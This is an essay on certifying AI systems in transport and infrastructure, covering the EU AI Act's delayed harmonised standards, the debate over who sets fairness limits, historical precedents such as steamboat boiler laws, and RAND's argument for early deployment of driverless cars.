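By 2019, dozens of organisations had published AI principles that resembled those of medical ethics. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt asked in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) whether these would work for AI as they do in medicine. He argued that high-level principles hide disagreement instead of resolving it. Everyone can sign up to fairness because each person can interpret it in their own way.

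He found four differences between medicine and AI development. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and owe duties to the patient, while AI developers usually work for a company whose interests may differ from those of the people affected. Medicine has a long professional history that gives its principles detailed meaning. Its methods for putting them into practice, including ethics committees, have been tested. And a medical regulator can stop a doctor who breaks the rules from practising, but no comparable body can do this to a machine-learning engineer.

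If Mittelstadt is right, an assessor who certifies "fairness" directly is certifying one interpretation of it. In the example above, one assessor could certify network A as fair because it misses fewer people, while another could certify network B as fair because it treats children and adults alike.

This objection is weaker against principles that somebody has already made specific. Safety engineers likewise certify that a function meets requirements derived from a hazard analysis, rather than certifying "safety" in the abstract. Mittelstadt still recommended treating ethics as a continuing process and considering licences for developers of high-risk AI. But his argument leaves open who should decide how to interpret the principles.

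### Who has the right to choose?

The European Commission gave much of that work to standards bodies when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. The act sets broad requirements, and harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail, but they are running late. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that this would move the real rule-making into private organisations. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have long experience with machinery and electrical equipment but little with fundamental rights. Consumer groups and charities find it hard to take part in standard-setting, and the European Parliament cannot veto a harmonised standard.

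A committee of suppliers can set a limit on how far a machine's guard may be from its blade well enough, because engineers know most of what matters. A limit on how much more often a car may fail to detect darker-skinned people than lighter-skinned people also depends on what citizens owe one another. Suppliers have no special authority on that question, and they have a financial interest in the answer.

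*Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) examines how standards bodies could handle value questions. They could answer the questions themselves, but they lack democratic legitimacy. They could instead write down whatever consensus they find, as one major body has usually done. If there is no consensus, the standard stays vague and each developer decides what fairness requires.

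They prefer standards to specify minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, and to leave the value choices to the people a system affects and their representatives. A carmaker would have to measure its miss rates for adults, children and people of different skin tones in a prescribed way, and publish the results. A city could then decide whether to license a driverless taxi with network A's figures.

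An assessor could certify such a disclosure fairly easily, since the figures are either correct or not. Disclosure suits taxis better than private cars or aeroplanes, because a pedestrian doesn't choose which cars drive past and an aeroplane can't meet a different fairness limit at every airport. Someone still has to set a common minimum for products that cross borders.

### Steps that an auditor can follow

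Ethics standards and audit schemes already exist. IEEE 7000, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, prescribes a process for dealing with ethical concerns during design and leaves the values open. For the person detector, developers would work roughly like this:

1. They describe how and where the car will be used, and who could be affected.
2. They consult those people, identify the values at stake and rank them. Parents near a school might put children's safety first.
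3. They turn each important value into a requirement, for example that the car must protect children as reliably as adults.
4. They translate that into a technical requirement, such as a miss rate for children no more than half a percentage point above the rate for adults at 40 metres.
5. They assess the risk of failing to meet it, choose a design that reduces the risk, and keep records that others can inspect.

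An auditor can check that each step took place and that the requirement in step 4 follows from the value in step 2. A tester can then measure the two rates. This is a good answer to the complaint that values are too vague to check. But a company that consulted motorists instead of parents could rank avoiding needless stops first, allow a gap of five points, and still conform to the same standard.

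The inspection company TÜV Austria and the Johannes Kepler University in Linz went further towards judging the product. Their 2021 paper *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* presents an audit catalogue for machine learning that covers secure software development, functional requirements, data quality, data protection and ethics. It grades applications into four levels by how critical their decisions are for people, the environment and organisations. An auditor can ask for evidence on each item in the catalogue.

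The 2021 catalogue covered only low-risk applications of supervised learning, so a network that triggers emergency braking would have been outside its scope. Some of the catalogue's developers later argued for stricter core requirements. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter called for a precise definition of the conditions of use, minimum performance based on risk, and tests on independent random samples. This approach is very well suited to certifying a limit on how often a system fails to detect children, but it barely addresses effects on jobs or human autonomy.

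People outside engineering also disagree about whether to audit steps or measure results. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that certificates should rest on independently verified outcomes in real use, because a record of good procedures doesn't show what happened to the people affected. They compare AI with cars, where buyers rely on tests as well as the manufacturer's account of its methods. They also want certifiers to look for both benefits and harms.

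The Digital Trust Council published their paper, which advocates a certification scheme. The paper is right that attendance at a course on bias is poor evidence about a network. But outcomes are useful for certification only where people agree which ones to count, and a scheme that adds up benefits and harms requires more value judgments than one that limits harms. Outcomes can also be verified only after a system is in use, which is too late to protect the first pedestrians it encounters.

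### Safety limits rest on values too

Certification can't be neatly divided between engineers who handle safety and politicians who handle ethics, because numerical safety limits also depend on value judgements. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes aviation's quantitative thresholds as the measuring instrument that AI regulation lacks, but no experiment produced those thresholds. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit, for example, goes back to a judgement about how many accidents were tolerable.

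Other safety standards depend on values just as openly. ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one that people judge unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". The UN regulations on automated driving also rely on the term "unreasonable risk". The safe.trAIn engineers compared their train with a human driver, which assumes that society accepts a driver's mistakes in exchange for rail travel. Even counting every death equally, whether the victim is a passenger who chose to travel or a child crossing the road, is an ethical decision.

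Engineers have certified against value-laden limits for decades, which weakens the claim that values make certification impossible. The objection about who has the mandate to set those limits is harder to answer. In aviation, a public authority with a legal duty publishes the limit, and people who think it is too lax know whom to blame. When each carmaker chooses its own miss rate and decides whether to average it over adults and children, perhaps nobody outside the company will notice that it has made a choice.

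Governments could take over some of these decisions without defining fairness in general. A vehicle regulator could rule that any limit on missed pedestrians applies separately to children and to people of each skin tone. Network A would then fail, and a test laboratory could show this with a few hundred images of children.

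## Why does it take so long to agree on a standard?

An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. Even a one-sentence rule, such as a requirement that a detector find children as reliably as adults, would probably take that long to become an international standard. The standards for the EU's AI Act have already taken longer. The European Commission requested them in May 2023, and by late October 2026 only one had legal effect.

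### From proposal to publication

ISO, the IEC and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC use similar procedures, with roughly these durations:

| Stage | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National standards bodies vote on whether to start the project and what it should cover | 12 weeks |
| Drafting | A working group of experts writes the text | A year or more |
| Committee draft (ISO and IEC) | National bodies comment on the draft, sometimes more than once | 8 to 16 weeks each time |
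| Enquiry | National bodies consult interested people in their countries, comment and vote | 12 weeks |
| Final vote | National bodies accept or reject the text | 8 weeks |
| Publication | Editors prepare the finished document | Several weeks |

If a standard needs only one committee draft, the votes and consultations take less than a year. Most of the remaining time goes into writing the text and answering comments. The much-delayed aviation standard ED-324 received about 1,800 comments. Discussing each one for five minutes would take a working group 150 hours, or 75 weekly two-hour meetings.

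The experts work by consensus. They reach it when no important group still firmly opposes a substantial part of the text and the committee has tried to reconcile the conflicting arguments, even if not everyone agrees.

Suppose a draft standard requires developers to test a person detector on "every group likely to be in its path". A robot maker objects that only trained adults enter its warehouses. A small company asks who will pay for the images, a disability organisation wants the text to name wheelchair users, and a statistician wants a minimum number of images per group. The committee can spend months working out a rule that addresses all four concerns, or it can quickly settle on "relevant groups", which gives an assessor little to check.

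### Who writes standards, and who pays

Standards bodies earn part of their income by selling standards, but they generally don't pay the experts who write them. Employers cover the experts' salaries and travel, and often a membership fee to the national standards body. A large carmaker can treat this as a normal business cost, but an independent researcher may have to attend meetings unpaid for years.

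The EU pays for some participation in standard-setting that the market doesn't fund. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission listed its average yearly grants to four organisations: €1.65 million to one for small businesses, €1.37 million to one for consumers, €833,000 to one for environmental groups and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). These grants have to cover the organisations' work on all standards, not only those on AI.

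ETUC still finds it hard to influence standards. In slides for a January 2026 seminar, published by CEN and CENELEC (2026), it complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. The national bodies cast the votes, and ETUC does not have the 34 experts it would need to send one to each. It can issue a formal opinion on a draft, but says this right has "limited teeth".

### Two missed deadlines

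CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. It has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for the planned AI Act by April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays |
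| June 2025 | The Commission replaces its request and sets a deadline of 31 August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the first standard, and the EU postpones the rules on high-risk AI |
| October 2026 | The Commission recognises the first standard as a harmonised standard |

The first request came more than a year before the act's text was final, so the committee had to work out the details of a law that politicians were still changing.

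The second deadline was unrealistic from the start. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) gave the committee ten weeks, although it described the subject as technically complex and novel. According to Euronews (2025), CEN and CENELEC had already said in April that the work would continue into 2026.

The finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had cited it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A company that follows it is now presumed to meet the act's requirements on quality management.

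The other standards were still in development on 21 October, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025). The Commission's request for standards also covers risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. It expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it again.

### What the act covers in transport and infrastructure

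The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, and most of its obligations apply to "high-risk" systems. Makers of these systems have to manage risks, check their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, or because the act lists its use.

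Most transport systems are in neither position as far as the detailed obligations go, because the act leaves them to the laws of their own sectors:

| System | Main law | Do the high-risk obligations apply directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Person detector in a car | Vehicle type approval | No |
| Runway warning in an airliner | Aviation safety | No |
| Obstacle detector on a train | Railway interoperability | No |
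| Person detector on a warehouse robot | Machinery safety | Not since the 2026 amendment |
| Camera that stops lift doors closing on people | Lift safety and the AI Act | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Learned relay that cuts off a fallen power line | AI Act | Yes, from 2 December 2027, if it counts as a safety component |

For cars, aircraft and trains, the act instead requires EU officials to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write new sector rules on AI safety components. EASA's 2025 proposal for aviation is an early result. A harmonised standard for the AI Act therefore won't give a carmaker a presumption of conformity for its person detector, though officials may borrow from it when they write vehicle rules.

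The act directly covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists transport in general as an example of critical infrastructure, but road traffic is the only form of transport in the act's own entry. A learned system that prevents conflicting green lights at a junction would probably be covered.

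### What the 2026 amendment changed

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. Sources differ on when the EU adopted the amendment. The European Parliament's research note gives 29 May 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) records that Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

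The obligations for uses on the act's own list were postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as lifts from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the preamble, the late standards were one reason why complying had become a heavier burden than expected.

The amendment also reduced overlap between the AI Act and product laws. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that machinery no longer falls directly under the act. Instead, the Commission can add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. A maker of warehouse robots will then have one main set of rules, but has to wait for the Commission to write the part on AI. For products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, the Commission can waive individual AI Act requirements where the product law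 already gives equivalent protection.

A commentary on *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the amendment inserted the same paragraph into seven more articles of the main aviation safety law. Under that paragraph, officials must take the act's high-risk requirements into account when they write implementing rules, and the existing aviation authorities stay in charge.

The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to its preamble, a system performs a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only improves efficiency or convenience doesn't count. The definition would therefore cover a relay that protects people from a fallen line, but probably not a network that forecasts electricity demand to save fuel.

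In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the EU mostly gained time. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the act still demands too much of high-risk systems. The delay helps power companies only if the missing standards appear well before December 2027, because engineers need time to apply them.

### Unsettled science or slow procedure?

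Agreeing on a standard takes so long in large part because the science is unsettled. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, observes that regulators asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art. A committee would have to write testable requirements for robustness, for example, when researchers still disagree about how much testing a neural network needs.

The committee's progress supports this explanation. It finished the standard on quality management first, and companies have used quality-management standards for decades. The most delayed drafts include those on trustworthiness, datasets and bias. The same committee worked on all of them under the same rules, so the subject probably accounts for much of the difference in timing.

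Committees can be slow even when the science is old. Smith points out that the revision of Europe's main cement standard has dragged on for more than ten years. The third edition of IEC 61508 took about four years to get from committee draft to final vote, even though it hardly deals with AI.

The European Commission requested standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, in the *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The first one appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That took about 21 months from the request, compared with about 38 for the AI Act, but both took about 25 months from the adoption of the law. By this measure, requesting the AI standards early saved no time, perhaps because the committee couldn't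 settle much until it had the final law.

The committees struggled to agree even on new projects and their scope. The Commission's research centre, the JRC, found in 2024 that these disagreements had strained the committees' decision-making. CEN and CENELEC's *Development process in CEN-CENELEC Joint Technical Committees* also requires the technical boards of both organisations to approve each new project of a joint committee.

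Experienced drafters are scarce too. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from the committee's secretariat, explains that the great interest in AI brought in many experts who had never drafted a standard. Some of the experienced drafters are also in demand at ISO and the IEC, whose joint AI committee had 44 published standards and another 48 in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). Adding volunteers may slow a committee down at first, because it receives more comments from people who are still learning the rules.

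### One standard for every kind of AI

The AI Act's standards have to work both for software that sorts job applications and for software in the relays that protect power lines. A requirement that suits both will tend to be vague. "The provider shall choose suitable measures of accuracy" applies to any system, but gives a relay maker almost no guidance. A limit on missed faults per year would be much more useful to the relay maker, but it would be meaningless for recruitment software.

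About a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. The committee is also preparing a more specific standard on computer vision, which could help developers of person detectors. But each specialised standard needs its own drafters and has to be consistent with both the general standards and the sector's own standards.

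The committee couldn't save time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard to which many AI companies are already certified. The Commission ruled it unsuitable for the act's article on quality management because the standard and the act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems. European experts had to write EN 18286 instead.

Fundamental rights are another source of disagreement. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) observe in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that the AI Act is the first law to rely on harmonised standards as evidence that a product respects fundamental rights. This brings disputes about values into the committee. These disputes probably matter less for a relay than for recruitment software, but the makers of both have to wait because the same general standards cover both products.

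### The shortcut of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC's technical boards agreed on emergency measures at a meeting on 14–16 October 2025. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would give final comments on these drafts before each went to public Enquiry as usual. If a draft did well in the Enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a final vote.

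Leaders of several AI standards projects objected within days. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they said that giving drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary of the dispute by the law firm CMS, reports that drafters expected the plan to do serious harm.

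CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that all national members and interested parties could still comment during the Enquiry. Those comments are an important safeguard, but if CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote, the committee deals with them only in the next version. If a railway company showed during the Enquiry that a robustness test gives misleading results at long range, the committee could still publish the test and correct it only after companies had built products around it.

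The shortcut did not produce a full set of standards within a year. The quality-management draft was already close to its Enquiry when the boards met, so its success is weak evidence about the six drafts the small group was handling.

### How much influence do companies have?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the people on their AI committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they took part. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) sorts them by affiliation:

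| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The Commission told the Ombudsman almost the opposite. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee.

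Neither figure is a complete count. The campaigners found fewer than half of the 300 or so experts, and people who advertise their committee work online may not be typical. The questionnaire's results depend on who answered and how they described themselves, so a consultant could count as "independent" there but as corporate in the other figures. Outsiders can't make a complete count without a public list of the experts.

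Numbers also don't fully measure influence. A multinational with offices in several countries can join the national standards body in each. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about hearing similar opinions from representatives of seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Consultants don't have to disclose who pays them. Companies with internal AI policies can offer them as a first draft, and the discussion then starts from their text.

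The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that many participants prefer standards about good practice to enforceable requirements. A supplier of person detectors might similarly prefer an instruction to "consider the needs of vulnerable road users" to a limit on how often a detector misses children. This suggests that company influence may affect how strict the standards are more than how long they take.

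The Commission defends the industry's central role on the grounds that companies have much of the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It also points out that the organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management. Excluding everyone with a commercial interest would remove most of the people who know how the systems work, but the Commission could ask participants to disclose such interests without excluding anyone.

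### The Ombudsman asks for more openness

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the committee's minutes. The Commission answered that it held no list of affiliations, and that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another.

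The legal argument is about when a standard becomes law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in free access to the law justified disclosing harmonised standards. The Commission accepts this for finished standards that the Official Journal has cited. But it argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for a meeting to explore whether the Commission could legally require more openness (Anjinho, 2026).

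The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of their work before approving it. She still encouraged the Commission to use its influence to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent. Her office announced this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

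The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to act on her suggestions, and the Commission doesn't run the committee. But publishing affiliations would let outsiders check both sets of figures, and it wouldn't have to add much to the drafters' work.

### The case for slow consensus

The committee's secretariat argues that consensus takes time but is crucial to the quality of a standard. People who work on different products notice different mistakes. Suppose carmakers drafted a test that counted only people at least 50 pixels tall in the camera image. That might suit a car, but a person 600 metres ahead of a train is about eight pixels tall. A railway engineer reading the draft could point this out before anyone had to use the test.

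Mistakes in a standard are much harder to correct after publication than before. When CEN and CENELEC adopt a European standard, their members have to make it a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. Manufacturers then design products, buy test equipment and sign contracts based on the standard. Smith notes that standards under the EU's machinery law have been withdrawn in several waves.

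Consensus also makes companies more likely to use a standard, which matters because harmonised standards are voluntary. A supplier that helped write a test knows how to carry it out and has already had a chance to object. If most suppliers ignored the standard and devised their own methods, assessors would again have to judge each method separately.

The Commission could potentially have moved faster by writing "common specifications" itself, which the act allows when suitable standards are missing. It told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning to, because it values the technical knowledge and the agreement between industry and society that go into standards. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

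These are good reasons to take time over a test method that thousands of companies will use. They don't justify some delays, such as months of disagreement over which committee should write it. A committee can correct only the mistakes that somebody points out. If no disability organisation can afford to attend, the draft may pass every vote without anyone asking how the test treats wheelchair users.

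## Should deployment wait for standards?

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. ISO published its first specification for AI in road vehicles four years later and is still preparing the full standard. Engineers have put other dangerous machines into service before there were standards for them, sometimes with a much longer gap.

### Three earlier gaps

| Technology | Early use | First firm requirements | Gap | What ended it |
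|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers on American boats | 1807 | Federal law of 1852 | 45 years | Explosions that killed hundreds |
| Steam boilers on land in the United States | Early 1800s | ASME code of 1915 | About a century | A factory disaster in 1905 |
| Software in airliners | Late 1970s | DO-178 in 1981, much stricter in 1985 | 2 to 8 years | An industry committee |
| Programmable controllers in safety functions | Early 1980s | IEC 61508 in 1998 | More than 15 years | Poor early installations, then national guidelines |

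Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required inspections but gave inspectors no criteria, and *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) found that it had no measurable effect. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed over 700 people in the eight months before Congress passed a new law. That law required inspectors to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working level.

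That test probably worked. Langlois and colleagues estimate that without the law there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles on the western rivers in 1853, compared with an actual rate of 2.2. By 1860 the gap was smaller, with an estimated 3.7 without the law and an actual 2.2. However, the rate had already fallen from about 80 in 1825 to under 6 in 1851, as builders improved their boilers and pumps. Most of the decline therefore came before any effective regulation, although passengers died while the builders were learning.

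Boilers on land kept exploding, 159 times in 1880 alone according to *The True Harnessing of Steam* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME's *140 Years and Counting* notes that no state had a legal code for boilers in the 19th century. In March 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. ASME published its boiler code in 1914–15, the first comprehensive standard for designing, building and testing boilers.

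Aviation moved much faster. McWha (1990), in *Life-Critical Digital Flight Control Systems*, dates the first digital autopilots on commercial aeroplanes to the late 1970s. A committee on their software started work in May 1980, and the FAA's *Advisory Circular* on the subject dates the first DO-178 to November 1981. Elliott (2011), in *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, explains that this thin document contained no specific objectives and that the industry soon agreed it needed revising. The 1985 edition was rigorous, but entire projects failed because companies and authorities disagreed about how to satisfy it. Still, it was in place when the Airbus A320 entered service in 1988 as the first airliner whose main flight controls depended on computers. An airliner can't carry passengers without a certificate, so manufacturers had good reason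 to help write the criteria.

Programmable controllers are small industrial computers that run machinery. Refineries used them for years, but Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, recalls that doubts about their reliability kept them out of direct safety roles, which engineers left to relief valves and electrical relays. In the 1980s, controllers began to take on these roles. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011) lists problems found in the early installations, including inadequate safety requirements, poor workmanship and documents that did not match the plant. In an analysis of 34 control-system incidents, 60% of the failures had been built into the system before it went into use. Brazendale acknowledges that the sample is small.

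Britain's safety regulator published a booklet in 1981 and fuller guidelines in 1987, so British plants had guidance during the last 11 years of the gap. The international standard also came too late for much of the equipment. *Legacy systems and today's safety standards* (Duran, 2013) gives an estimate that about 66% of the programmable systems then running in the process industry predated it. Duran worked for ABB, which sells replacements, but even half that share would mean that many plants still relied on controllers designed without the standard.

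A gap of a few years between the first use of driverless cars and standards for them is not unusual compared with the gaps for boilers and controllers. But neither of those histories shows whether using the technology before standards existed was worth the harm.

### RAND's case for starting early

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that compares road deaths in a future with driverless cars and one without them. Users enter assumptions about how much people drive, how quickly driverless cars spread, how safe they are at first and how fast they improve. The model then calculates the deaths each year.

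RAND's *The Enemy of Good* used it to compare policies. One policy admits cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. The researchers ran 500 scenarios. Early admission saved more lives in the short term in most of them and in the long term in all of them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two examples:

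| | Admit at 10% safer | Wait for near perfection |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer than human drivers | 2035 | 2040 |
| Driverless cars cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The initial 10% contributes very little to these totals. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and some simple arithmetic shows how driverless cars would change that figure:

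| Share of miles | Safety compared with human drivers | Change in deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% more dangerous | +370 |
| 10% | 10% safer | −370 |
| 80% | 90% safer | −26,600 |

Almost all of the benefit comes from the last row, so the timing of that stage matters most. If waiting for a standard delayed the whole rollout by a year, roughly one year of those savings would be lost by 2070, or 26,600 more deaths. A three-year delay would mean about 80,000 more deaths. These estimates apply only if the wait stops all progress and the rest of RAND's assumptions hold.

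### What the model takes for granted

In all 500 scenarios, the safety of the first cars and the speed of improvement are inputs, and Kalra and Groves state that the model does not predict them. If every scenario assumes that the first cars are 10% safer than human drivers, agreement among the scenarios is not evidence that real cars will be that safe.

A regulator could not check in advance that a car is 10% safer, either. By the method Kalra and Paddock used for their mileage figures, it would take about 22 billion miles of driving to show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is 10% below the human average, and the cars would kill about 220 people over that distance. Kalra told Transport Topics that "no one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety" (*Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*). A rule that admits cars once they are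 10% safer would therefore rely, in practice, on their makers' belief that they are.

Waymo's later record suggests that such a belief can be right by a wide margin, but Uber and Cruise presumably believed in their cars too. A policy has to cover every company that applies, so one fleet's good record only partly supports it.

The other assumption is that cars improve with use. RAND argues that learning algorithms get better as they are exposed to more roads and weather. This is plausible on average, but more miles help only if someone notices the mistakes and corrects them without causing new ones. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it. In RAND's own two examples, selling cars early makes them nearly perfect only five years sooner, in 2035 instead of 2040. Most of the extra lives saved come from selling the cars 20 years sooner.

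Human-driven cars are also improving, with features such as automatic braking, which leaves fewer deaths for driverless cars to prevent. The model lets users include these improvements but leaves out hacking. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of a driverless-vehicle company at the time, and says neither he nor the company influenced the work.

RAND compared levels of performance and did not consider whether a standard should come before deployment. Its argument also applies poorly to trains and airliners, which already kill very few passengers. A learned component that replaces a driver or pilot could therefore save few lives, and waiting for a standard mainly costs money.

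### Reasons to hold back

The people killed when an early pedestrian detector fails are mostly not the people a later one saves. Steamboat passengers at least chose to buy a ticket, but pedestrians have no say in which cars drive past them, and nobody asks wheelchair users whether they accept the risk while developers collect better training data.

Pedestrians never agreed to the risk from drunk drivers or from driverless cars, so if driverless cars are safer, a ban exposes people to a greater risk without their consent. The lack of consent is therefore a much stronger objection to deployment while evidence that the cars are safer is missing. It also remains a strong objection if the average risk falls but shifts between groups, for instance from adults to children.

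Losing public trust could also lead to deaths. In *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?*, Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar argue that automated vehicles must be at least as safe as people expect ordinary cars to be. According to RAND, Kalra herself worried that a backlash after one crash could stop the industry and cause the greatest loss of life in the long run. She thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The Uber and Cruise crashes closed only those two programmes, but they show how quickly a crash can lead to a shutdown.

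Liability is harder to settle without a standard. Suppose a driverless taxi hits a wheelchair user whom its neural network failed to detect. The victim might sue the operator, the carmaker or the company that supplied the network. To decide whether any of them was careless, a court needs to know what a careful company would have done. If there is a published test, the court can check whether the company passed it, but otherwise it has to choose between the opinions of expert witnesses.

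A clear rule is not enough to get victims paid, however. The 1838 steamboat law made owners liable and treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless they proved otherwise. Langlois and colleagues found that few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

### A standard that came too early

Besides the successful pressure test, the 1852 law required a safety device that failed. It contained an alloy that was supposed to melt when a boiler overheated, letting steam escape as a warning. According to Bernhardt's *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008), the US Treasury promoted one design, the Evans Patent Safety Guard, and had put it on hundreds of boats by 1855.

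Engineers and inspectors complained that the alloy melted at pressures well below the permitted limit. Some engineers wired the guards down so they couldn't work. In February 1859 the *Princess*, which had a guard on every boiler, exploded in Louisiana and killed scores of people. Several senior government inspectors wanted to drop the alloy, but the Treasury Secretary replied that they had no power to repeal a requirement set by Congress. The law did not change until 1871. The guard's supporters blamed tampering instead of the alloy. They may have been partly right, but the guards couldn't protect people if engineers routinely disabled them.

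The pressure test required a result, that the boiler hold, and let builders choose how to achieve it. The alloy rule prescribed a method before anyone had shown that it worked. A committee on neural networks could make the same mistake. If one had required developers to activate 95% of a network's neurons in testing, companies would have built tools and hired staff to meet the figure, even though that percentage is a weak measure of how thorough the tests are.

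Even good standards can lock developers into particular methods. Elliott complains that some of the "objectives" in DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the avionics software standard, were particular methods, including the most demanding coverage test, and left no room for alternatives. The next edition did not appear until 2011.

A weak standard can also give false assurance. Under the 1838 law, an inspector's only income was the $5 the owner paid for each inspection. Inspections were often careless or fraudulent, and even an honest visual inspection of a boiler was almost useless without a pressure test. Passengers still boarded boats with valid certificates. The National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) found that modern software certification schemes have a mixed record and some are largely ineffective.

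It is often hard to tell which kind a standard is. Thirty years after the first DO-178, Rushby (2011) was still discussing possible explanations for why the guidelines seemed to work, in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. One protection is an expiry date, such as the six-year limit on ISO's Publicly Available Specifications. Another is to begin with requirements that are likely to stay useful whichever method is adopted, such as reporting miss rates separately for children.

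### Permits in stages

Under staged permits such as California's, a company earns more freedom as it gathers evidence. Each stage limits how many people an unsafe system can hurt, and the regulator can move the company back a stage.

California has used its power over permits quickly. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and it barred Waymo from freeways two days after the last of Waymo's incidents in closed lanes. Waymo could keep driving on city streets, where its record was good. Recalls and lawsuits rarely work as fast or as precisely.

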